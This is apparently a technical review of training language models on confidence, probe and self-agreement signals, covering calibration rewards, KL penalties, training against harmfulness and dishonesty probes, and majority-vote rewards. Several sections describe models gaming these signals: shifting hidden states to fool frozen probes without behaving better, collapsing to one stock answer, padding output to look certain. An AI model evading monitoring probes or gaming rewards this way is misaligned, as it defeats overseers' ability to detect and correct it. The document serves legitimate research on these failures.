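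The theory doesn't predict every result. On the hard questions in BigMath, another mathematics dataset, the doubled Brier term should also have favored giving up, but accuracy was 31.9 percent, about the same as the 32.3 percent with the correctness-only reward. The hybrid reward never favors giving up, yet its accuracy on DeepMath fell well below the correctness-only result. Training problems other than the incentive may explain that drop.

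A calibration test would not have detected the collapse. A model that always answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 has a perfect Brier score, because its confidence matches its accuracy of 0. Stated confidence isn't an internal signal as defined earlier, but the same incentive would arise for an internal signal if the developer rewarded the model only for making that signal match correctness.

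The same could happen in abstention training, although this is an inference from the scoring-rule results. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions but refuses 40, including 10 that it could have answered correctly. Only 75 percent of its refusals are justified. If training then makes it lose the ability to answer those 10, every refusal becomes justified and over-refusal falls to zero, even though it still refuses the same 40 questions. But its accuracy when forced to answer every question falls from 60 to 50 percent.

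The incentive to forget would be strongest if the developer rewarded the model for refusing exactly the questions that its current version can't answer. Fine-tuning on fixed "I don't know" targets doesn't reward forgetting in this way. It could still damage the model's knowledge as a side effect, and the old "unknown" labels would then appear more accurate than they were at the start.

### What the usual safeguards limit

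Early stopping limits how long optimization can exploit errors in the signal. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement becomes too small. If the developer knows an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, the rule guarantees that training stops before the true reward begins to fall. It prevented every such fall in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

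In the example with the score 2x + y, the rule would stop at the boundary, with x at 2/3, although continuing would raise x to 1. It has to stop because continuing would lower another true reward at the same angle from the proxy. If the assumed bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

A developer with an answer key can instead stop training when accuracy on held-out questions peaks. This doesn't improve a poor signal, and accuracy may have risen little by then. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on a sample of 84 questions was 50.0 percent at step 15 of 476, 44.0 percent at step 30 and 33.3 percent at step 45, so the earliest of these three checkpoints was the best.

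A KL penalty limits how far the model's outputs can move, but doesn't remove a bad incentive. Suppose that before training, a model says "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 in 1 percent of its samples for a question. In the rest, it attempts an answer with a confidence of 0.7 and is correct 70 percent of the time. Under a pure Brier reward, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty says "Unknown" about 3 percent of the time when the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, and about 99 percent of the time when β is 0.01.

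Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The KL penalty is weakest against rare answers with enormous errors. Raising the probability of such an answer from one in a million to 1 percent adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the answer's score is 1,000 points too high, the average score rises by about 10. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose title states that KL regularization does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

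A small logged divergence can also be misleading. At step 45 in *Better Call Reward*, it was about 0.007. If this were the divergence over whole answers, accuracy on the same questions could differ from the starting model's by at most about 6 percentage points. But accuracy fell by nearly 17 points between steps 15 and 45, which suggests that the logged figure was an average per token. That average can be tiny even when whole answers change considerably.

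The amount of divergence a proxy can support depends on its training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The attainable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, allowing more divergence brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Increasing M from 1,000 to 1 million doubles log M but raises the attainable gain by only about 41 percent. These results concern preference comparisons, so they don't provide a specific KL limit for a correctness probe.

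Retraining the proxy during optimization should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, would add β · d · log k to the final gold score. Each extra stage would therefore add less than the one before. They derived this from their formula and did not test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, cites an analysis that also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

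A reward for correct answers can remove the model's incentive to know less if it is large enough relative to the calibration reward, whereas early stopping and a KL penalty only restrain that incentive. Tan and colleagues prove that if a correct answer gets 1 point, the Brier term can have a weight of at most 1. They also analyze a reward that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 75 percent. Becoming less accurate never increases the best available reward, but improving from 30 to 60 percent accuracy doesn't increase it either, because abstaining is still better.

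A correctness reward requires an answer key or a reliable grader, so it can't directly prevent the signal from separating from correctness on questions that no one can grade. It also doesn't teach a model to express doubt. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of rewards that don't favor giving up, the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident model.

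## What happens when a model is trained directly against a probe?

When a developer adds a frozen probe to the loss, the model can lower the probe's score without changing its behavior. If the developer instead keeps refitting the probe as the model changes, behavior can improve, and a fresh probe can still detect the unwanted property afterward. The main evidence comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which trained models against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. A smaller study tested toxicity. Neither used a correctness probe, so applying their results to correctness is an inference.

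### A loss built from probe scores

The linear probes in the main study score every token of a response with

z = w·h + b

where h is the token's hidden state and a positive z indicates harm or dishonesty. Training then minimizes a *hinge loss*, which for one token is

max(0, 1 + z)

A token with z = 2 adds 3 to the loss, a token with z = −0.4 adds 0.6, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. While the loss is above zero, its gradient points along w and has the same size regardless of the score, so each training step pushes the hidden state toward the harmless side. The push stops once z reaches −1, whereas with cross-entropy it would only weaken. In practice, the two losses gave very similar results.

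At each step, the current model writes new (*on-policy*) responses to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scores them. The gradient changes only the hidden states of text the model has already written. But later layers compute the next token from those states, so the model may write something different at the next step. If training used a stored set of harmful texts instead, the wording could never change, so the model could lower the loss only by representing harmful text as harmless.

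The full loss adds a KL penalty:

L = L_probe + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ)

Here p_base is the starting model's next-token distribution and p_θ is the current model's. The penalties described earlier compare the two models on the current model's own samples, while this one uses a fixed pool of answers to ordinary requests. It therefore protects the model's general abilities but doesn't measure how much its responses to harmful prompts have changed.

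The study compared three ways of handling the probe:

- A frozen probe kept its original weights throughout the run.
- An updated probe continued training from its current weights after every change to the model. For harmfulness, the researchers ran the same 1,500 stored responses, half of them harmful, through the changed model and trained a single probe for 2,000 more steps on the new hidden states.
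- In the third version, the researchers discarded the probe after every change and fitted a fresh one on the same responses.

Refitting the probe prevents a uniform shift in the hidden states from permanently lowering the loss. Suppose harmful responses score 2 and harmless ones −2, so a harmful token adds 3 to the loss. If training shifts all the hidden states so that every score falls by 3, harmful responses score −1 and harmless ones −5. The frozen probe's loss is now zero, although the model still writes the same harmful text and the two groups are as far apart as before. Refitting puts the boundary back between the groups, so harmful responses score 2 again and the loss returns to 3. Training then continues to change the model until it writes something else.

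### Frozen probes failed, refitted probes worked

For harmfulness, the study used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no moderation mechanism, and a Llama 3 8B model whose refusal behavior the researchers had removed. Both assistants comply with harmful requests. The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that a second language model assigns to each response.

When the probes were frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 for both models and every type of probe. The hidden states had shifted across the fixed boundary, much as in the example. When the probes were refitted, harmfulness fell substantially. The table gives the scores on 40 other harmful prompts. The "16 nonlinear probes" read the hidden state through a small encoder, and a token counts as harmless only if all 16 classify it as harmless.

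| Model and probe | Before training | Frozen | Updated | Fresh at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The differences between updated and fresh probes may be noise. When the same models were evaluated again on the same 40 prompts, the result changed from 0.22 to 0.35 for the Llama model with one updated probe, and from 0.22 to 0.38 for the one with 16 fresh probes. The advantage over frozen probes held in both evaluations. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same pattern, but it seems to describe an earlier version of this work rather than an independent replication.

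The updated and fresh probes pointed up to about 90° away from the original probe. This angle may exaggerate the change in the model, because many directions can separate the same two groups. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten probes to one unchanged model, using different samples of the same kind of data. The average cosine between the probes was 0.25 (about 76°). The comparison is loose because the main study always refitted on the same texts, but it supports Tsatsos's advice to measure a probe's performance instead of its angle.

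Lower harmfulness scores rarely meant the model had learned to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of responses in the selected models with updated probes. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Other responses appeared to comply but contained only placeholders. Many responses were broken text, particularly from Mistral. When asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, one model wrote an introductory sentence and then counted upward from 1.

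This outcome follows from the objective, since a probe loss penalizes certain hidden states but gives no example of a good response. The usual benchmarks didn't reveal the problem. The selected models kept at least 95 percent of their average score on exam questions, school mathematics and following instructions, partly because the researchers had chosen them by that criterion. They also refused at most 6 percent of 250 harmless prompts.

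### Honesty improved on questions the model could already answer

The researchers used the same method to make Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. They fitted the probes on stored examples of honest and deceptive responses and applied the loss at 16 layers instead of one. They then tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that compares the belief a model states when asked plainly with its response under pressure to say otherwise. One prompt, for example, is a demand for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. A response counts as honest if it doesn't contradict the model's stated belief.

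Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, to 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The responses stayed coherent, unlike many in the harmfulness experiments. The trained model typically challenged the false premise or admitted something the original model had concealed.

With 100 prompts, each of these rates has a standard error of about 0.05. If the two models' results were independent, the smallest gain, 0.16, would be a little more than twice the standard error of the difference. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint by its score on these same prompts, so the gain on new prompts would probably be smaller. They report no frozen-probe results for honesty, so the evidence that the probe needs refitting comes only from the harmfulness experiments.

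MASK is designed to measure honesty separately from correctness. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital, and says so under pressure, counts as honest. In the study's published examples, the model gave the right answer both before and after training when asked without pressure. Training made its statements match what it already believed, which is easier than correcting a false belief.

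### Could a fresh probe still detect the property?

After training, the researchers fitted a fresh linear probe on each selected model and tested it on held-out examples. For harmfulness, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 after training against updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99. Training against frozen probes also gave AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90 for harmfulness, so updating the probes during training wasn't necessary to keep harmfulness detectable, although it did improve behavior.

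A fresh dishonesty probe did much worse on MASK responses. It scored 0.73 on the starting model, 0.72 on the model trained against one probe, and 0.69 on the model trained against 16. Training hardly changed the score, but the probe was already weak on the data the researchers used to measure honesty, so a developer could not have relied on it to catch those lies before or after training.

The stronger results also come from stored texts the trained model did not write. They show that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that a probe would catch the model's own remaining harmful responses. In one harmless recipe from a trained Llama model, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", although the average score was low. The probe may therefore partly detect the subject rather than the harm.

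The dishonesty probes may have a similar ambiguity. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when a truth probe is fitted only on tasks that call for truthful answers, the true answer is always the one the task prescribes. The probe could have learned to detect either. In the main study, the deceptive examples came from models instructed to deceive, so a probe fitted on them could be partly detecting the instruction. That would help explain its weakness on MASK, but so would an ordinary difference between datasets.

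Probes can also fail when training doesn't target them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which the reward never depended on deception probes, but reinforcement learning still lowered their average AUROC on a new kind of task to 0.376, which is below chance. According to *Honesty Is a Race*, a fresh probe for the training task still separated honest from dishonest code in that work. To tell whether a probe loss damaged a probe, a developer therefore needs a control model trained the same way but without the probe loss.

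### Choosing examples and penalizing hidden states

Wehner and Fritz's toxicity study includes such a control and compares two ways of using a probe. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small model without alignment training, to reply to toxic online comments. They trained each probe on 500 of the model's replies, which a separate text classifier had labeled toxic or nontoxic.

In the first method, the starting model wrote five replies to each comment and a probe scored them. Direct preference optimization then trained the model to favor the reply with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The probe only selected replies, so no gradient passed through it. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also used the text classifier to select replies.

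The second method fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments and added a frozen probe's score to the loss. This was meant to let a model learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. Wehner and Fritz tested both methods with one probe and with an *ensemble* of ten. They averaged the ten scores for the preference method and used the probes in turn for the penalty.

After training, the researchers measured three sets of probes: the ones used in training, two held-out probes fitted on other examples, and two new probes fitted on the trained model. Before training, 22 or 23 percent of the model's replies were toxic, depending on the measurement.

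| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from the text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
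| Toxic comments, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Penalizing one probe lowered its AUROC by 0.032 compared with fine-tuning on the same comments without a penalty. AUROC fell by only 0.010 for the held-out probes and rose by 0.015 for the fresh ones, so the damage was mostly limited to the penalized probe. With ten probes in the penalty, AUROC fell by 0.016 for the training probes, 0.014 for the held-out ones and 0.001 for the fresh ones. Using ten probes halved the damage to the training probes but didn't protect the others. Wehner and Fritz conclude that an ensemble adds little when a developer can fit new probes afterward.

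The penalty also did little to change the model's behavior. Toxicity fell from 38 to 35 percent, a difference of three replies on a test of 100 prompts. In separate runs with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz raised the weight of the penalty from 1 to 1,000 and tried three ways of combining the scores. Toxicity ended between 32 and 42 percent, compared with 40 percent without a penalty. This agrees with the frozen-probe results for harmfulness. The use of stored comments may also explain the small effect, because the comments remain toxic whatever the model learns, so the penalty in effect trains the model to represent toxic text as nontoxic.

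The preference results are harder to interpret. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads, because it must distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. That could explain why selecting with a probe preserved detection better than selecting with the text classifier. But chance could account for much of the difference, because each figure comes from a single training run and few toxic replies remained. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 prompts, the classifier condition had only 11 toxic replies, and its two AUROCs have standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.09.

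The high AUROC of the training probes is less surprising, since this method never pushes hidden states along a probe's direction. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a study of other training, which found that a probe fitted beforehand also stayed largely reliable even when training used its score, as long as no gradient passed through the probe.

### Would refitting work for correctness?

The result depends first on whether the probe's labels change during training. The main study could refit its harmfulness probe after every step because the labels of its 1,500 stored responses never change. Answer-level labels of true or false don't change either, so a developer could refit a probe on them in the same way.

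A probe for known and unknown questions would take far more work to refit, because its model-level labels require new graded answers each time. With 1,500 questions and ten answers to each, refitting after each of 50 steps would require 750,000 graded answers. If the developer kept the original labels, more of them would become outdated as the model changed, but the probe could still have a high AUROC on them.

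Correctness probes also differ from harmfulness and deception probes in how a model can satisfy them. A model can avoid a harmful response by writing something harmless, and it can avoid a lie by saying what it believes. But if it doesn't know the capital of Australia, a correctness probe gives it no information about the answer. Training could help if the model already answers "Canberra" in some of its samples, by making that answer more common. Otherwise, the easiest way to a better score might be a true but useless reply, such as "The capital of Australia is an Australian city", which is the counterpart of the fajita recipe. Newman and colleagues' claim filter favored short and vague claims, which suggests that a correctness probe would reward such replies.

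The experiments were short, which limits what they can show about any of these properties. At 16 responses per step, the harmfulness runs used 800 responses over 50 steps, and the honesty runs used 480 over 30. The selected honesty models with one linear probe and with 16 nonlinear probes came from steps 17 and 18, after fewer than 300 responses. Longer training against an updated probe might improve behavior further, or it might eventually make the property harder to read with any linear probe.

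Direct evidence on correctness comes from studies that used a probe to select training data or tested it after fine-tuning. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) studies tool calls, in which a model fills in the values of a request to another program. A linear probe reads the hidden state just before each value and predicts whether the value will be correct. The study used these predictions to choose fine-tuning data. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.982 at the next training checkpoint, and AUROCs across model sizes ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 before and after fine-tuning. *Honesty Is a Race* also cites work in which a probe fitted on a base model, and applied unchanged after fine-tuning, still separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Neither model was trained against the probe, so these results don't show what would happen if the loss included a correctness probe.

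### The dispute over training on model internals

Some people think developers should not train on such signals at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued against it in a 2025 post, *The Most Forbidden Technique*. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* summarizes the concern that a model may learn to evade the tools people use to audit it without behaving any better, and the developer would then be unable to notice. The argument became more heated in 2026, partly because Goodfire, which developed Prasad and colleagues' method, began to offer a training platform and demonstrated the method on it.

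In *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) argues for more research on this kind of training. He says that some goals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify through its internals than through its outputs. He also notes that all training optimizes some proxy for good behavior, and sees no reason in principle to accept outputs as a proxy but forbid internals. He thinks experiments should determine whether interpretability tools still work after such training.

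Nanda considers the strongest objection to such training to be that developers should keep interpretability as a test set, used only to check a finished model. A commenter on his post argued that this matters more for internals than for outputs, because hidden states can still provide a separate check on a model trained on its outputs. If a developer trains on the hidden states and the bad behavior disappears from them, the model may only have learned to represent it differently. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools and that one may keep working when another breaks. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the test set, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

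Nanda expected regularly refitted probes to be more dangerous than frozen ones. He argued that a developer can probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, whereas repeated refitting would push the model toward representations that no simple probe can read. He also expected refitting to make the training more effective, and the harmfulness experiments clearly support this. They give little support to his prediction about danger, because fresh probes performed about equally well after all three versions of the training. However, some later layers did become harder to read when the researchers fitted a fresh probe at every step. A run of 50 steps is also a weak test, because Nanda attributes the danger to pressure that accumulates during training.

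*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* takes a middle position, accepting training on internals if the developer reserves some measures for validation that are not closely related to those used in training. This is difficult because two probes may share blind spots or both deteriorate when training targets one of them. For instance, Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes differed from the training probes only in the examples used to train them. Both sets read the same layer and used labels from the same classifier.

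The post also separates direct from indirect pressure on a probe. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the update is proportional to

A(y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, and A(y) measures how much better its reward is than that of other responses. A probe's score can change A(y), but the gradient passes only through the probability of the text. Training can therefore make a high-scoring text more common, but no term in the update teaches the model to write the same text with different hidden states, whereas a probe in the loss can do exactly that.

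Experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, which the post reviews, fit this distinction. Adding a probe penalty to the reward didn't make hidden states drift further than they did under reinforcement learning without the penalty. Refitting the probe during training also made little difference to how often the model became honest, whereas with a harmfulness probe in the loss, refitting determined whether training worked. In other work, training against detectors has produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the detector, the training algorithm and the regularization.

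Some commenters on Nanda's post disagreed about whether reinforcement learning or a gradient through the probe is safer. One expected reinforcement learning to do more damage, because the model would learn habits that defeat many probes, while a gradient through one probe would probably defeat only that probe. The frozen-probe results fit the prediction about gradients, since fresh probes recovered the signal. Taufeeque and colleagues' finding about drift is evidence against the prediction about reinforcement learning, at least for the tasks they studied.

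The objection about test sets is weaker for correctness than for deception when an answer key exists. The developer can measure accuracy without looking at the hidden states, so if the model evaded the probe, it would score high on the probe without giving more correct answers. On questions that no one can grade, the hidden states may be one of the few checks available, and training on them makes that check less independent.

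## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

A developer without an answer key can use reinforcement learning by sampling several answers to each question and rewarding those that agree with the others. Accuracy often rises at first, because the most common answer tends to be right more often than a single sample. But the reward also pushes agreement toward 100 percent on every question, including those where the most common answer is wrong, so agreement stops predicting correctness.

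### Why the most common answer takes over

With a *majority-vote reward*, the model answers a question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that this reward drives the probability of the most common answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. For simplicity, they assume that the KL penalty is negligible, that the vote always selects the answer the model is most likely to give, and that each possible answer has its own adjustable score, so training on one question doesn't affect another.

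Let p be the probability of the top answer and q₁, q₂ and so on the probabilities of the others. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Only the top answer earns a reward, so the expected reward equals p.
2. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Raising the top answer's score slightly therefore increases p at a rate of p(1 − p), and raising another answer's score decreases p at a rate of p·q for that answer.
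3. Training changes each score in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. The top answer's score rises and the others fall, so the top answer keeps its lead.
4. Each score's contribution to the growth of p is the square of its rate in step 2. Adding the contributions gives

dp/dt = p² · [(1 − p)² + q₁² + q₂² + …]

The right-hand side is positive whenever p is below 1, so p never falls below its starting value p₀. It therefore grows at a rate of at least p₀²(1 − p)² and approaches 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

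The published proof has a gap at the last step. It establishes that p keeps rising and can't exceed 1, but convergence to 1 doesn't follow from this, because a rising sequence can have a limit below 1, as 0.5, 0.6, 0.65, 0.675 and so on approaches 0.7. The formula for dp/dt, which follows from a lemma in the same paper, closes the gap.

Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers Sydney with probability 0.5, Canberra with 0.3 and Melbourne with 0.2. Sydney's probability initially grows at a rate of 0.095 while Canberra's falls at 0.063, so about two-thirds of Sydney's gain comes from Canberra, the correct answer.

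Real votes are noisier than the proof assumes. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one wins a vote among 15 samples 21 percent of the time. Early in training, a close vote can therefore push the model toward either answer, though the more likely one has the advantage.

A KL penalty keeps p below 1, but only slightly when the penalty weight β is small. The best policy multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by e^(1/β). Sydney's probability would rise from 50 to 73 percent at β = 1, and to 99.995 percent at β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.0001 in their experiments.

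### Accuracy can rise while the signal disappears

Suppose a model answers ten questions. On each of seven, it gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. On each of the other three, it gives one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time and the right answer 30 percent of the time. The table compares the model before training with the predicted limit of training.

| Measure | Before training | After convergence |
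|---|---|---|
| Agreement, seven questions with a right majority | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement, three questions with a wrong majority | 50% | 100% |
| Average accuracy of a single answer | 65% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 70% | 70% |
| AUROC of agreement | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chance that ten samples include the right answer, three questions with a wrong majority | 97% | 0% |

Training raises accuracy by 5 points without giving the model new knowledge. It only makes a single sample as accurate as a vote among the starting model's samples, which would already have been right on 70 percent of the questions. Training also makes agreement a worse measure of accuracy, which is a simple example of Goodhart's law. Agreement was close to calibrated at the start, averaging 71 percent, but it now overstates accuracy by 30 points.

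A KL penalty preserves the ranking in theory, but makes it impractical to detect by sampling. At β = 0.1, the odds of the top answer become about 88,000 to 1 on the first seven questions and 22,000 to 1 on the other three, so a developer would need tens of thousands of samples per question to see the difference.

### Agreement without accuracy in experiments

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, measured agreement and accuracy during *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the test questions without their answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, using TTRL, which rewards answers that match the model's own majority vote. Agreement rose much faster than in a run that rewarded the true answers, and it soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy leveled off at around step 125.

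Accuracy rose from 7.5 to 22.1 percent in Yang and colleagues' main results, although they conclude that the greater consistency did not improve accuracy. The run with true answers reached 62.7 percent, but part of that may be memorization because the model trained on the test answers. If the ceiling for agreement was close to 100 percent, agreement ended up nearly 80 percentage points higher than accuracy.

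Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a more extreme failure. They trained several models on 1,024 questions, using votes among 16 sampled answers as the reward. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving the same final answer, 0, to unrelated problems, such as how to prepare a sucrose solution and how to find the maximum speed of a wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because all the samples agreed.

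The convergence argument doesn't predict this outcome, because it treats each question separately and 0 is unlikely to have been the most common answer to both problems. A real network uses the same weights for every question, so it can learn to give the same answer to all of them and win every vote. In the ten-question example, accuracy would then fall to 0 percent instead of rising to 70 percent. The model could still solve both problems, however. Its written reasoning contained the correct results, 68.4 grams of sucrose and the formula for the wheel's speed, before it gave 0 as the final answer.

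Among the smaller models in this experiment, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, improved with majority voting. A three-billion-parameter Llama model got less accurate at mathematics while its reward increased.

### Rewarding certainty instead of agreement

A developer can also reward the model's certainty about each token, which requires no vote. Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed this in a method called Intuitor. Their reward, *self-certainty*, is the average over an answer's tokens of

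KL(U ‖ p)

where p is the model's distribution over the next token and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, self-certainty is 0 if each has a probability of 0.5. It is 0.51 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 if they are 0.99 and 0.01. It has no upper limit, and it is the same whichever of the two tokens is right.

Rahman and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues' work as showing that self-certainty can replace verified rewards, but in their own longer tests, performance with self-certainty collapsed in every setting. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty but remained stable with majority voting.

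One possible reason is that majority voting depends on the final answer, while self-certainty can rise without any change in it. Suppose a response has 20 tokens with an average self-certainty of 0.5. If the model adds 80 highly predictable filler tokens that average 1.6, the average for the whole response rises to 1.38.

### Does a fixed target prevent the collapse?

Both of these rewards come from the model in training, so the target changes as the model does. Rahman and colleagues didn't use a frozen copy of the model as the scorer, but another of their experiments is a rough comparison. They replaced the true answers to some training questions with the model's own most common wrong answer, taken from 96 samples. These labels reward the same answer that a wrong majority vote would, but they stayed fixed throughout training.

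Qwen models trained on fixed labels kept their gains in mathematics and science even when up to 70 percent of the labels were wrong. This suggests that the changing target did more damage than the wrong labels. A model that answers 0 to every question earns almost nothing when the labels are fixed. The comparison is loose, because the correct labels came from an answer key and the fixed-label experiment used 2,048 questions instead of 1,024. Other models also tolerated wrong labels less well. A Llama model's gains in mathematics shrank once half the labels were wrong.

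Agreement would stop indicating correctness even if the training target stayed the same. If a developer took one vote before training and rewarded the majority answers throughout, the convergence argument would still apply, and the probability of each of those answers would approach 1. A fixed target would, however, prevent the model from drifting toward a single stock answer.

### When do the gains last?

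Training on majority-vote answers can match training on true answers, at least for a while. Zhang and colleagues trained three models for one pass over a set of mathematics problems and tested them on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. CoVo is their own reward, described below.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, vote among four samples | Trained on majority votes | Trained on true answers | Trained with CoVo |
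|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.6 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.4 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 78.4 |

Voting among four samples from the untrained model gave 62 to 67 percent of the improvement from majority-vote training. This fits the ten-question example, in which training only teaches the model to give the answer that won the vote. But these test questions weren't in the training data, so the model must also have learned something that carried over to new problems.

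The same Llama model gained 4 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment but got worse in Rahman and colleagues'. The length of training may explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues trained for 846 steps of 64 questions each, or about 53 passes over their 1,024 questions, while Zhang and colleagues made one pass. The two studies also used different questions, algorithms and scoring. Zhang and colleagues report that majority voting eventually caused Qwen2.5-3B to collapse in their training curves, although the same model matched supervised training in the table. Results for this reward therefore depend heavily on when the developer stops training.

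The benefit of majority voting also depends on the model's earlier training. Yang and colleagues found that, averaged over three mathematics tests, majority voting achieved 79 percent of the gain from training on true answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 88 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 97 percent for the newer Qwen3-8B. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 40 and 38 percent. If a model already solves most problems, its majority answer is right more often, so the vote gives it better labels.

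Rahman and colleagues tested whether extra preparation could make majority voting work for a Llama model. They trained the three-billion-parameter base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions to 43,500 problems, which included long reasoning. Majority voting then raised its accuracy substantially. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not produce this benefit. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions without first training on the mathematical text also helped, but less.

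The researchers attribute the improvement to *faithfulness*, meaning that a model's written reasoning supports its final answer. Before this preparation, Llama models often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't justify them. Although the reinforcement learning used no labels, the preparation that made it succeed relied on them to keep only worked solutions with correct final answers.

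### What happens to abstention thresholds?

A developer who sets an agreement threshold before this kind of training can't rely on it afterward. In the ten-question example, with a threshold of 65 percent, the model at first answers the seven questions whose majority answer is correct and refuses the other three. After convergence it answers all ten and gets three wrong. No other threshold can separate the correct answers from the wrong ones, because every question now has the same score. Refusing the lowest-scoring third fails for the same reason.

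The signal becomes hard to use even before the model's answers fully converge. Suppose training has raised agreement to 99 percent on questions where the majority answer is right and 97 percent where it is wrong. If the developer measures agreement with ten samples per question, most questions get a perfect score and the AUROC is only about 0.58.

Rewarding true answers also makes a model's responses less varied. Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning on mathematics problems, where a lower value means less variety. Entropy was 0.150 before training, 0.065 after training on majority votes and 0.033 after training on true answers. Agreement on final answers, a separate measure, rose when Yang and colleagues trained with true answers. A developer should therefore remeasure agreement after any reinforcement learning, even if the rewards come from a reliable answer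 key.

Refusals create a further problem if the vote counts "I don't know" as an answer. Suppose a model says "I don't know" in 55 percent of its samples for one question and 45 percent for another, and the rest of its samples for each question all give one answer. Training would make it always refuse the first question and never refuse the second. Refusing every question would earn the full reward, just as answering 0 did. Excluding refusals from the vote removes this incentive, but then the model learns nothing from the reward about when to refuse.

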